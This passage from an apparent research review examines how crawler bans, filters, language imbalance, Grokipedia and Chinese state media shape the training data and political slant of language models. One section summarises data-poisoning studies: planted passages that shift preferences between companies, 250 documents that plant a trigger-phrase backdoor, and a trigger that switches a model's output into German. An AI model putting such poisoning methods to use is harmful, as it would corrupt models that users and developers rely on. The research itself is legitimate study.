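Archived copies of the files show how quickly this happened. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its training crawler GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI program. By January 2024 half of them did, and by May 2025 almost 60%. The share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the same period. In May 2025, 52% of the reputable sites barred GPTBot and 48% barred CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl and thus for most open datasets. In July 2024, a month after reports that the crawler of the search company Perplexity ignored robots.txt, 26 sites that had given it partial access shut it out.

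Sites can also refuse a crawler's requests, whatever their robots.txt says, and the difference between reputable and misinformation sites is less clear in these refusals. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. Under an older Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Comparing robots.txt files alone therefore overstates how open misinformation sites are, at least to some crawlers.

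Newspapers have more reason than most sites to keep crawlers out. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reports in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of top sites bar AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% bar all automated visitors. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) found that only 18 of 569 young software and finance companies (3.2%) barred an AI training crawler in their site files in October 2026. The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but the result is plausible because such companies' websites exist to attract customers. A training corpus can therefore lose a newspaper's review of a product but keep the seller's description of it.

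### How much text a ban keeps out

Websites use robots.txt files to ask crawlers to stay away, but the files cannot block them. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers comply by putting four versions of the file on a Duke University website for two weeks each. Under the strictest version, which closed the site to nearly all crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot requested only the robots.txt file itself. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, ignored the ban almost completely. Under a milder version that left one folder open, about 70% of GPTBot's requests went to closed pages. Under each of the two stricter versions, 15 of the 47 bots studied never checked the file.

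The test covered a single site and could identify only crawlers that sent their names. Some of the bad behaviour may have come from other crawlers using a well-known crawler's name. The test would also have missed any crawler that passed as an ordinary visitor.

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access and so has a commercial interest in the problem, estimates that 30% of visits by AI bots in the last quarter of 2025 broke explicit robots.txt rules, according to Digiday. For Europe in the first half of 2026, PPC Land (2026) reports a TollBit figure that about 15% of the programs that fetch pages for AI services broke such rules. These programs fetch single pages, often to answer a user's question, so their visits affect retrieval, not the training corpus. For training, the best available evidence is that the large American developers mostly respect a complete ban and that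 some other companies do not.

A crawler that obeys a website's block still keeps the pages it collected earlier. Corpora such as Olmo 3's combine crawls from different years, so one may well include a newspaper article from 2019 even if the newspaper blocked crawlers in 2024. The corpus would lack the newspaper's reports on a war that began in 2025, and its coverage of the war would come from sites that still allow crawling, including any that copied or summarized those reports. A developer can fill this gap by paying to license the newspaper's text, but the text is not added to Common Crawl or the datasets built from it. The gaps in open datasets therefore probably overstate what the richest developers lack, while smaller developers that rely on those datasets have all the same gaps.

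According to *terms.txt* (2026), AI crawler bans covered almost none of the text in the corpora concerned in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of all tokens and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained websites.

In the English part of FineWeb, Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. The share first jumped in late 2016, when the number of pages from these outlets more than doubled. It jumped again from late 2024, apparently because independent broadcasters were blocking crawlers.

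The rise is smaller, from 33% to 82%, under the 2022 classification of outlets. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and in 2025 the American government's international broadcasters, such as Voice of America, moved from the independent group to the controlled one. State media of both kinds also made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Their share of the news pages must be higher, but the study did not calculate it.

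### What filters and word lists remove

Developers discard far more text than publishers withhold. In the best-known early audit of what remains after filtering, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, Google's filtered selection from Common Crawl, in 2021. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they found large amounts of patents, Wikipedia articles and American news. They also found that Google's blocklist, which removed pages containing certain words, disproportionately removed text in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he at home" is a complete sentence.

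*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended that part of the audit to twelve open corpora. In most of them, a classifier attributed between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents to African American English, far less than one would expect from the number of speakers in the United States. The blocklist used for C4 removed 8% of all documents (about 30 million of 395 million) but 37% of those in African American English (166,000 of 447,000), based on a comparison of C4 with a version that had not gone through the list.

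These counts are rough because the classifier mislabeled many of the documents. When three native speakers read a sample, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. They judged that about half of the texts with those features were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The blocklist partly achieved Google's aim, since the readers found fewer offensive texts in the filtered version. But it also removed ordinary speech that contained a listed word.

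More sophisticated filters have a similar problem. Deas and colleagues ran sixteen of them on web texts in African American English and in the English that white Americans typically write. Thirteen, including filters for language and toxicity as well as quality, were more likely to discard the texts in African American English. Two of the three exceptions were trained partly on Wikipedia as an example of good text, so training on formal prose does not always produce this bias.

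Filters differ in whose mentions they remove from training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples from a 2024 crawl and counted which mentions of named people disappeared. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women but 2.3% of those of Western men, partly because it targets pornography. Among Western women, it and similar filters removed pornographic actors most often. A second list, meant to catch hate speech, was triggered most often by "slave", a word that also appears in histories of slavery.

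Quality filters removed many more of the mentions. One trained to prefer text like Wikipedia's removed between 11% and 17%, depending on the group, and another trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended removed between 33% and 45%. Both removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. Quality filters were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the harmful-text filters had marked.

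None of these studies measured political opinions, and the agreement among the four corpora in Ceron and colleagues' study suggests that filters do not greatly change the balance of left and right. Filters could have a larger effect on particular subjects. If a filter discards many of the pages that residents of a neighbourhood have written about the police, the model will learn about policing there mostly from newspapers and officials.

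### Languages and countries

Differences between languages are much larger than any of these. According to *Reflections and New Directions*, the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. That is about 4.5 million English tokens for every Javanese one. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports that English made up about 93% of the training data for GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2, compared with 50% to 60% of the web.

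The English in training datasets is mostly American. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word, and counted both in six pretraining corpora. American spellings made up 73% of occurrences in Wikipedia, 75% in C4 and 87% in a collection of books. In 21 post-training datasets, American forms made up 76%, and in one category of safety data 87%. Spelling is only an indirect sign of where a text comes from, and it doesn't reveal the writer's opinions. But a corpus written largely by Americans will contain more about American politics, and more American assumptions about what is left, right or normal, than one written by English speakers from around the world.

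A dataset's language is a poor guide to the countries it covers. *AtlasNLP* (2026) tried to assign language datasets to countries and found that this works for Chinese, where 89.2% of the records are associated with China, but not for English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Swahili, which people speak in many countries. A corpus with plenty of French may contain very little from Senegal. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that in datasets of captioned pictures, English captions mentioned the United States, Britain and Canada too often and African and South American countries too rarely, while Japanese captions mostly concerned Japan.

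Li and colleagues found that state media also supply a noticeable part of the text in languages besides Belarusian and Uyghur, including 7.0% of the pages in Serbian written in Latin script and 6.8% of those in Khmer. Most of these pages come from government-controlled outlets. Even in Arabic, a large language, state media supply 5.3% of the pages, and 83% of those come from controlled outlets. These figures cover only websites that openly belong to state media. They leave out government text that private newspapers reprint, such as the state-coordinated Chinese articles that Waight and colleagues traced in the CulturaX dataset, and imitation news sites such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, whose pages also appear in Common Crawl.

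### Open datasets as stand-ins

All of these counts come from datasets that anyone can download, but the chatbots most people use were trained on other datasets. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a filter for harmful text in those on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. They found a few general sentences on the subject in the report on Google's Gemma models.

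The open datasets are reasonable stand-ins for web text in commercial datasets, because commercial developers crawl the same web and several open corpora are attempts to reproduce commercial ones. A pattern that appears in every open corpus, such as the excess of English or of American spelling, very probably exists in the closed ones too. Exact figures do not carry over, because a commercial developer may add licensed newspapers, books and its own users' conversations, apply private filters, and repeat some sources several times. Any of these choices could change the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text, and only the developer can measure the resulting ratio.

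## Experiments that change a model's training data

To test whether a text changes a model's answers, researchers train two copies of the model on different texts with the same settings, then ask both the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance, the difference between the texts caused it. The hard part is finding two texts that differ only in the feature being studied, such as political slant.

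Training a model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers take a model that has already been trained and train it further. Waight and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 2, using news scripted by the Chinese state.

### Censored encyclopedias and partisan news

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) used an early form of this design. They compared two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. One set came from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015. The other came from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia with 16 times as many entries. Baidu reviews edits before publishing them and allows articles on political subjects to cite only government media.

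Yang and Roberts measured whether the words for a concept lay closer to positive or to negative words. In one test, the positive words were synonyms of stability and prosperity and the negative words were synonyms of chaos and decline, because Communist Party propaganda contrasts China with Western democracies in these terms. Words connected with the party scored 1.05 standard deviations higher in the Baidu embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones, while words for democracy scored 0.50 lower and words for freedom 0.62 lower. By convention, 0.8 standard deviations is a large difference. With a general list of positive and negative words, the gap for the party grew to 1.39, but the gap for freedom disappeared.

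For dissidents and other people the party denounces, the two lists gave contradictory results. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people. Of the 18 they checked, two thirds had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia, even though it is much smaller than Baidu Baike. If censors remove nearly everything about someone, a model may learn too little about that person to pick up a slant.

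Yang and Roberts also trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples and changing only the embeddings. Accuracy was nearly the same (82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, for the best method), but the mistakes differed. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could have democracy as Taiwan does. One program labelled it negative with the Baidu Baike embeddings and positive, as the human readers had, with the Wikipedia embeddings.

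The different text clearly caused these differences. It is harder to establish that censorship caused the text to differ, because different people write the two encyclopedias, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of censorship.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, came closer to the design that researchers use today. They continued the training of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They tested the models before and after this training on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa cannot hold a conversation, so they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this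 statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. After training on left-wing Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). But most of the shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes. These findings are only partly reassuring, because both models are tiny by current standards and critics have long complained that the questionnaire's statements are vague.

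Feng and colleagues then turned versions of RoBERTa into hate speech detectors. The versions trained on left-wing text were better at recognising hatred of Black people, and those trained on right-wing text were better at recognising hatred of white people. The differences were under two points, and overall accuracy hardly changed. As with the Chinese headlines, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed these differences.

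### What Grokipedia contains

In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. On 27 October xAI launched Grokipedia, an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Grokipedia had 885,279 articles, about 12% as many as English Wikipedia, but they covered popular subjects. The matching Wikipedia articles received 69% of that site's page views in October.

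Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) copied nearly the whole site in its first days and found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from their Wikipedia versions than other articles. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia would be expected to do well by its own editors' standards, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, but reliability scores from outside Wikipedia showed a difference in the same direction.

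The size of Grokipedia's rightward lean depends on which articles one compares. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a classifier to estimate the probability that the author of each sentence in a biography supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. They scored each biography by subtracting the second probability from the first and averaging across sentences. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican politicians had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The average shift in score from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was 0.126 for these Republicans, 0.001 for 590 Democrats, and 0.002 for all 98,013 matched biographies, most of which were not of politicians.

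The average for Democrats combines shifts to the left and to the right. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians sound further left than Wikipedia's, so Koch and Posztos describe the encyclopedia as stretching the political spectrum instead of favouring one party. They also caution that the classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's positions, so a biography that lists more of a senator's conservative votes may score as the work of a conservative.

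*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four LLMs to judge both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles, and the bias more often favoured the politician than not. Grokipedia especially favoured politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia especially favoured social liberals. The percentages themselves mean little, because Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. But all four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. Vlahos and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of six pairs of articles, in which both encyclopedias mostly framed their subjects from the left and Grokipedia was only modestly further right.

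### Retraining a model on each encyclopedia

Wikipedia and Grokipedia suit an experiment well because they cover the same subjects and share much of their text. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) collected 52,304 political articles that exist in both. They used two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-8B with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3-32B with 32 billion, and trained one copy of each on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions. Each copy went through its text once, about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger.

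The researchers tested the retrained model in a debate. The model first gave its view on one of the 62 Political Compass statements, and another model, playing a user, then argued with it for five turns. The researchers assigned this user a political orientation and a position to defend, and varied the two independently. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, the first because it burdens workers and the second because the state has grown too large. LLM judges then decided whether the retrained model's last reply had accepted the user's argument, and human annotators checked a sample of such judgments.

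The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's acceptance rates for arguments from left-wing and right-wing users, adjusted for the position defended and other factors.

| Version of the model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Trained further on Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Trained further on Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

Both original models were more receptive to left-wing users. Training on Grokipedia text removed that difference, and the remaining differences of −1.2 and +0.1 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Training on Wikipedia text also reduced the difference, so Elbouanani and colleagues would have overstated Grokipedia's effect if they had tested it alone. In the larger model, the difference fell by 14.2 points with Grokipedia and 5.7 with Wikipedia. The effect of choosing one encyclopedia over the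 other is 8.5 points for the larger model and 14.4 for the smaller.

These effects are large for two encyclopedias that share so much text, but Elbouanani and colleagues trained only on political articles, where the two differ most. An AI system wrote one of the encyclopedias, and its articles cite different sources, so some of the effect may come from style rather than politics. The researchers used a single random seed, so their margins of error don't include chance variation between training runs.

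A difference near zero is also ambiguous, because a model could produce it either by treating both sides alike or by rejecting almost everyone's arguments. The results for the smaller model count against the second explanation, because after the Grokipedia training it was relatively more receptive to right-wing users, and most of all to the radical right. For the larger model, we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

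The experiment measures how a model responds to people who argue with it. It doesn't directly measure the opinions the model gives when nobody is arguing with it, and it doesn't reproduce how xAI trains Grok. But it is good evidence that 52,000 articles can change a model's political behaviour if the model is trained on them last.

### How much text it takes

Someone who publishes text on the web hoping to influence a model has no such advantage, since the text will be a tiny part of the corpus. Graf and colleagues tested this situation by writing short passages that favoured one company over a rival (the pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna) and mixing them into ordinary web text. They then trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

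The planted passages made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. For the largest model, which trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, even 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 copies of passages under forty words long. The researchers then took favourable statements that were not in the training data and compared the probability the model assigned to each with the planted company's name and with the rival's. The planted text clearly shifted these relative probabilities.

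A much-quoted result from October 2025 suggests that far less text may be enough. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which meaningless text followed an unusual phrase, to see whether the models would learn to produce nonsense whenever that phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

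The experiment planted a hidden fault with 250 documents, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can change a model's opinions. The phrase that triggers the fault hardly occurs in ordinary text, so the planted documents supply nearly everything the model learns about what follows it, however large the rest of the corpus is. But if a corpus has a million pages about a border dispute, 250 more make up about 0.025% of the pages on that subject, and most of the others may contradict them. An opinion also has to appear however a user words the question, while the fault only has to appear after one exact phrase. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

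The experiment with company preferences is weak evidence that a model's opinions depend more on the share of planted passages in its training data than on their number. Graf and colleagues kept this share the same for every model size but trained larger models on more text, so the largest model was trained on twenty times as many planted passages as the smallest. Before post-training, the two models' preferences were about equally strong. If the number of passages were what mattered, the largest model would likely have had a stronger preference, unless the effect had already reached its maximum.

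Not everything that people publish reaches the corpus either. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in the comment sections of web pages would, by simulating the steps on pages from Common Crawl. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the simulated comments there, 71.9% survived the extraction of readable text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for the Olmo 3 corpus. Together, these rates imply that a comment would pass every step on about 0.13% of all pages. That share is not negligible, given that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in that corpus.

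### Whether the effect survives post-training

After Graf and colleagues post-trained the models on example conversations that contained none of the planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in company preferences, and the two largest kept less than 15%. For example, if the planted text had raised the share of test statements on which a model favoured Boeing from 50% to 90%, and 15% of that shift remained after post-training, the model would favour Boeing on 56% of the statements.

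*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports more lasting effects. It planted preferences between products and between true and false statements in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the models still consistently showed the planted preferences after post-training. The planted texts looked like conversations with a chatbot, which may have helped their effects survive post-training, since that stage consists of such conversations. The larger models had also trained on unusually little ordinary text for their size. Neither difference fully explains the disagreement, since Graf and colleagues also tried the conversation format.

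Leanings that a model picks up from its corpus without anyone planting them may be more durable. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined social stereotypes in three model families and found that post-training changed the stereotypes' strength only modestly and left their relative order intact. Stereotypes aren't political opinions, but *The Neutral Mask* (2026) similarly argues that Llama 3.1's alignment training is shallow and leaves partisan structure in place.

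The change can be larger on particular questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on seven policy questions. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most of them, but it reversed the direction of the bias on some, such as stay-at-home parenting. The slant on China that Bladon and Bent found in the post-trained Qwen fits a wider pattern in which post-training moved answers towards the developer's country or region in six of the seven model families they studied.

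These results may differ because post-training tends to erase what a model learned from a few repeated passages, since little else in the corpus supports it, and to preserve associations that appear across millions of documents. Post-training can also add a slant of its own. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here tested it by planting the same opinion in a few repeated passages of one corpus and across many documents in another.

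The encyclopedia experiment can't settle the question, because Elbouanani and colleagues trained models on the new text after post-training. A developer would normally include an encyclopedia in the corpus before post-training the model. Post-training might then reduce the shift caused by Grokipedia, as it reduced the company preferences.

### From small models to large ones

Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens. The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the text planted in its training data concerned a trigger phrase, not politics. The figures from Graf and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more of a planted preference in post-training, but they come from five small models and one post-training recipe, which is a weak basis for predicting how a model hundreds of times larger would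 behave.

Continued training probably exaggerates the effect a text would have in pretraining, because the text comes last and in concentrated form, while in pretraining the same articles would be scattered among billions of others. But it may also understate the effect, because a finished model has already learned associations that new text must overcome. Elbouanani and colleagues also used a method that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might have shifted the models further.

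A compromise is to start from a model saved partway through pretraining. In the work on trigger phrases, the researchers did this with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose developers published its intermediate versions. They resumed training at the halfway point with planted documents that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of planted documents again determined whether the attack worked, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The same procedure would work with political text, followed by the rest of pretraining and full post-training. It would cost much less than two complete training runs, and a large developer could use it on a model close to the one it sells.

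## Chinese state media traced from the web to chatbot answers

Training experiments do not show whether the chatbots people use have absorbed any government's text. Waight and colleagues investigated this in a *Nature* article of May 2026, with China as their main case. They counted state text in a public dataset, ran a memorisation test and a training experiment, carried out two audits of commercial chatbots and compared 37 countries. They had no access to the companies' training data, so they could not trace an article from a Chinese newspaper into ChatGPT's answers. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together, but concede that each result alone could have other explanations.

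The researchers believe that the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional", and they do not claim that Beijing targeted American AI systems. Pro-Russian networks, by contrast, publish text for AI systems. The researchers also warn that governments now have a reason to seek such influence deliberately.

### Matching web pages to government scripts

To count state text, Waight and colleagues used two collections of examples, which they together call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly in coordination with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

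The researchers compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public dataset built from Common Crawl. For each pair of texts, they calculated the cosine similarity between all their sequences of five consecutive words. The similarity is 0 if the texts share no sequences and 1 if their sequences are the same. If each text has 500 different sequences and they share 100, the similarity is 100/√(500 × 500), or 0.2.

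Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. They set the threshold low because a crawled page also contains advertisements and often several unrelated articles. Two assistants checked the threshold by reading a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

By this test, 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same rate, while pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates of up to 24%.

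Only 12% of the matching pages came from a government or news site that the researchers could identify, compared with 8% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included several party and government outlets, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. A developer that excluded every known state website would therefore keep most of the matching pages.

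Usually only parts of a matching page overlapped with the state article. Waight and colleagues think more of the matches come from standard official wording spreading across the Chinese internet than from crawled newspapers that must print scripts. A matching page therefore contains some of the state's language but may not argue for anything.

They report that documents matching state text are about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages hosted on one site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way, 0.13% of the documents matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

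The 1.64% covers only text that the state directly scripted or selected. The researchers also searched a sample of CulturaX for text from 7.2 million articles by the state news agency Xinhua and from transcripts of state television's evening news. The match rates were higher, including for football and the weather, as expected from outlets that cover a wide range of subjects. None of these counts can include text that censorship kept Chinese writers from publishing.

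### Testing commercial models for memorised text

To test whether commercial models have learned such text too, Waight and colleagues gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first halves of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. A completion counted as memorised if turning it into the real ending took fewer than 0.4 changes per character of whichever text was longer. If the longer text had 20 characters, for example, at most seven changes were allowed.

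The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. One of the memorised phrases calls on people to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses, strengthen the Four Confidences, and achieve the Two Upholds".

A slogan like that is so rigid that a model might complete it without having learned much state media. The researchers tested this objection by counting how many different ways each ten-word opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Of the ordinary openings, 44% had only one continuation, compared with 6.5% of the state ones. The ordinary phrases were more rigid because many were boilerplate, such as the disclaimer that reposting an article does not imply agreement with it. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often.

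Slogans also appear on many other web pages, so completing one does not prove that a model was trained on the scripted articles. The researchers therefore took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half. The models reproduced the rest in 50 cases, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. The passages included one about a 2015 interest rate cut and one about Xi's condolences to Vladimir Putin after an aircraft fire in Moscow.

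The fifty cases make it very probable that the training data included such text, which is all the researchers wanted to show. They are well under 1% of the attempts, but models memorise little of their training data. The cases don't show whether the text changed any opinions, since a notice about interest rates has hardly any slant.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

The training experiment addresses the effect on opinions. Waight and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese and probably almost no Chinese state media. They trained three copies further:

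- The first copy read news articles that the government had scripted.
- The second read unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- The third read general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after the researchers had removed pages resembling state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then gave each saved version and the original model the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions with answers, mostly in English.

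The researchers asked each version of the model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same question and chose the one more favourable to China. The retrained model's win rate, the share of questions on which GPT-4o chose its answer, should be about 50% if the added training had no effect. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it was almost 80%.

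A win rate measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. An answer that uses a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as one that calls China a democracy. Many of the questions also come from one template with a different leader or institution filled in, so the 144 questions are not independent tests. The researchers also had the judge rate whether each answer, taken on its own, reflected positively on China, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

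Some changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described the system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news also answered no, and described China as a democratic country with a "people's democracy".

The answers did not always follow this order. When asked whether China's local elections are fair, the copy trained on scripted news answered that they are and praised the government's strict oversight. The copy trained on general web pages also called them fair and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system. The copy trained on unscripted state news gave the most critical answer, because it added that candidates need the government's approval.

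### Whether any Chinese text would have done the same

The general web pages also made the model's answers more favourable to China, so part of the effect may come from Chinese text in general.

But scripted news had a larger effect than either of the other kinds of text. The comparison with unscripted news is more informative, because those articles came from the same state-controlled press and covered similar subjects. However, the articles were matched by categories as broad as "business and finance", so the scripted ones may still have dealt more with Xi and the party's achievements. Part of the difference could then come from what the government chooses to script rather than how it words the scripts, which would be a different form of state influence.

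People in China wrote many of the general web pages under censorship, and removing pages that resemble state media does not restore the criticism that censors deleted. The gap between scripted news and general web text therefore measures the extra effect of the scripts and probably understates the total effect of state control.

Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and somewhat smaller in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less, and answers in English also became somewhat more favourable. If commercial models behave the same way, Chinese state media should have the largest effect on answers in Chinese. The chatbot audits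 tested that prediction.

### How closely the experiment resembles commercial training

An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that this model, unlike a commercial one, was trained almost entirely on propaganda, and found the result unsurprising. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large share of Chinese pages on sensitive political subjects, even if only a small share of Chinese text overall. They agreed that the experiment is only suggestive.

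As in other experiments with continued training, the new text came after all the other pretraining text, and this order probably exaggerates the effect. But post-training followed, as it does in commercial development, which makes the design more realistic in this respect than that of the Grokipedia experiment.

The researchers used much lighter post-training than a commercial developer would, which probably enlarged the effect. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the slant in the answers became smaller. Commercial developers post-train in many languages and on far more examples, which may remove some of what a model has learned from state media. Repeating the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 led to the same conclusions, so the result is not peculiar to Llama 2.

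### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media affect commercial models mainly through Chinese text, the models should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5, which was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They registered the design in advance and collected the answers in November 2023. The questions included whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress, China's legislature, is a "rubber stamp".

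The researchers translated each answer into the other language so that raters could compare both answers in the same language, sometimes Chinese and sometimes English. Otherwise, raters might have guessed from the language which answer was supposed to be more favourable. The translated answer was originally Chinese in half of the comparisons and English in the other half, so a dislike of translated prose should roughly cancel out.

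Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For the 70 questions about China, an average of 75.3% of them chose the answer to the Chinese-language question. For 191 questions about other countries, the average was 52.8%, which is no different from guessing, although the raters leaned towards the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English one on others.

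The researchers then repeated the test with an LLM judge and 828 questions about six countries. The judge rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. It showed no consistent preference on questions about the United States and Britain. For Russia and North Korea, whose governments Chinese state media often defend, the figures ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%.

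GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, so the judges might have shared the biases of the models they rated. Waight and colleagues had three people label a sample of the answers and used a statistical method to correct the estimates for the judges' errors. The corrected estimates were close to the original ones. The first test, which used only human raters, found a result in the same direction.

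At both companies, the more capable model had the larger gap between languages. One might expect the opposite from the experiment by Graf and colleagues, in which larger models lost more of a planted preference during post-training. The two results are compatible if post-training does not remove associations found in much of the text in a language. But the commercial models also differ in their data and post-training, so these four figures do not show that size caused the larger gaps.

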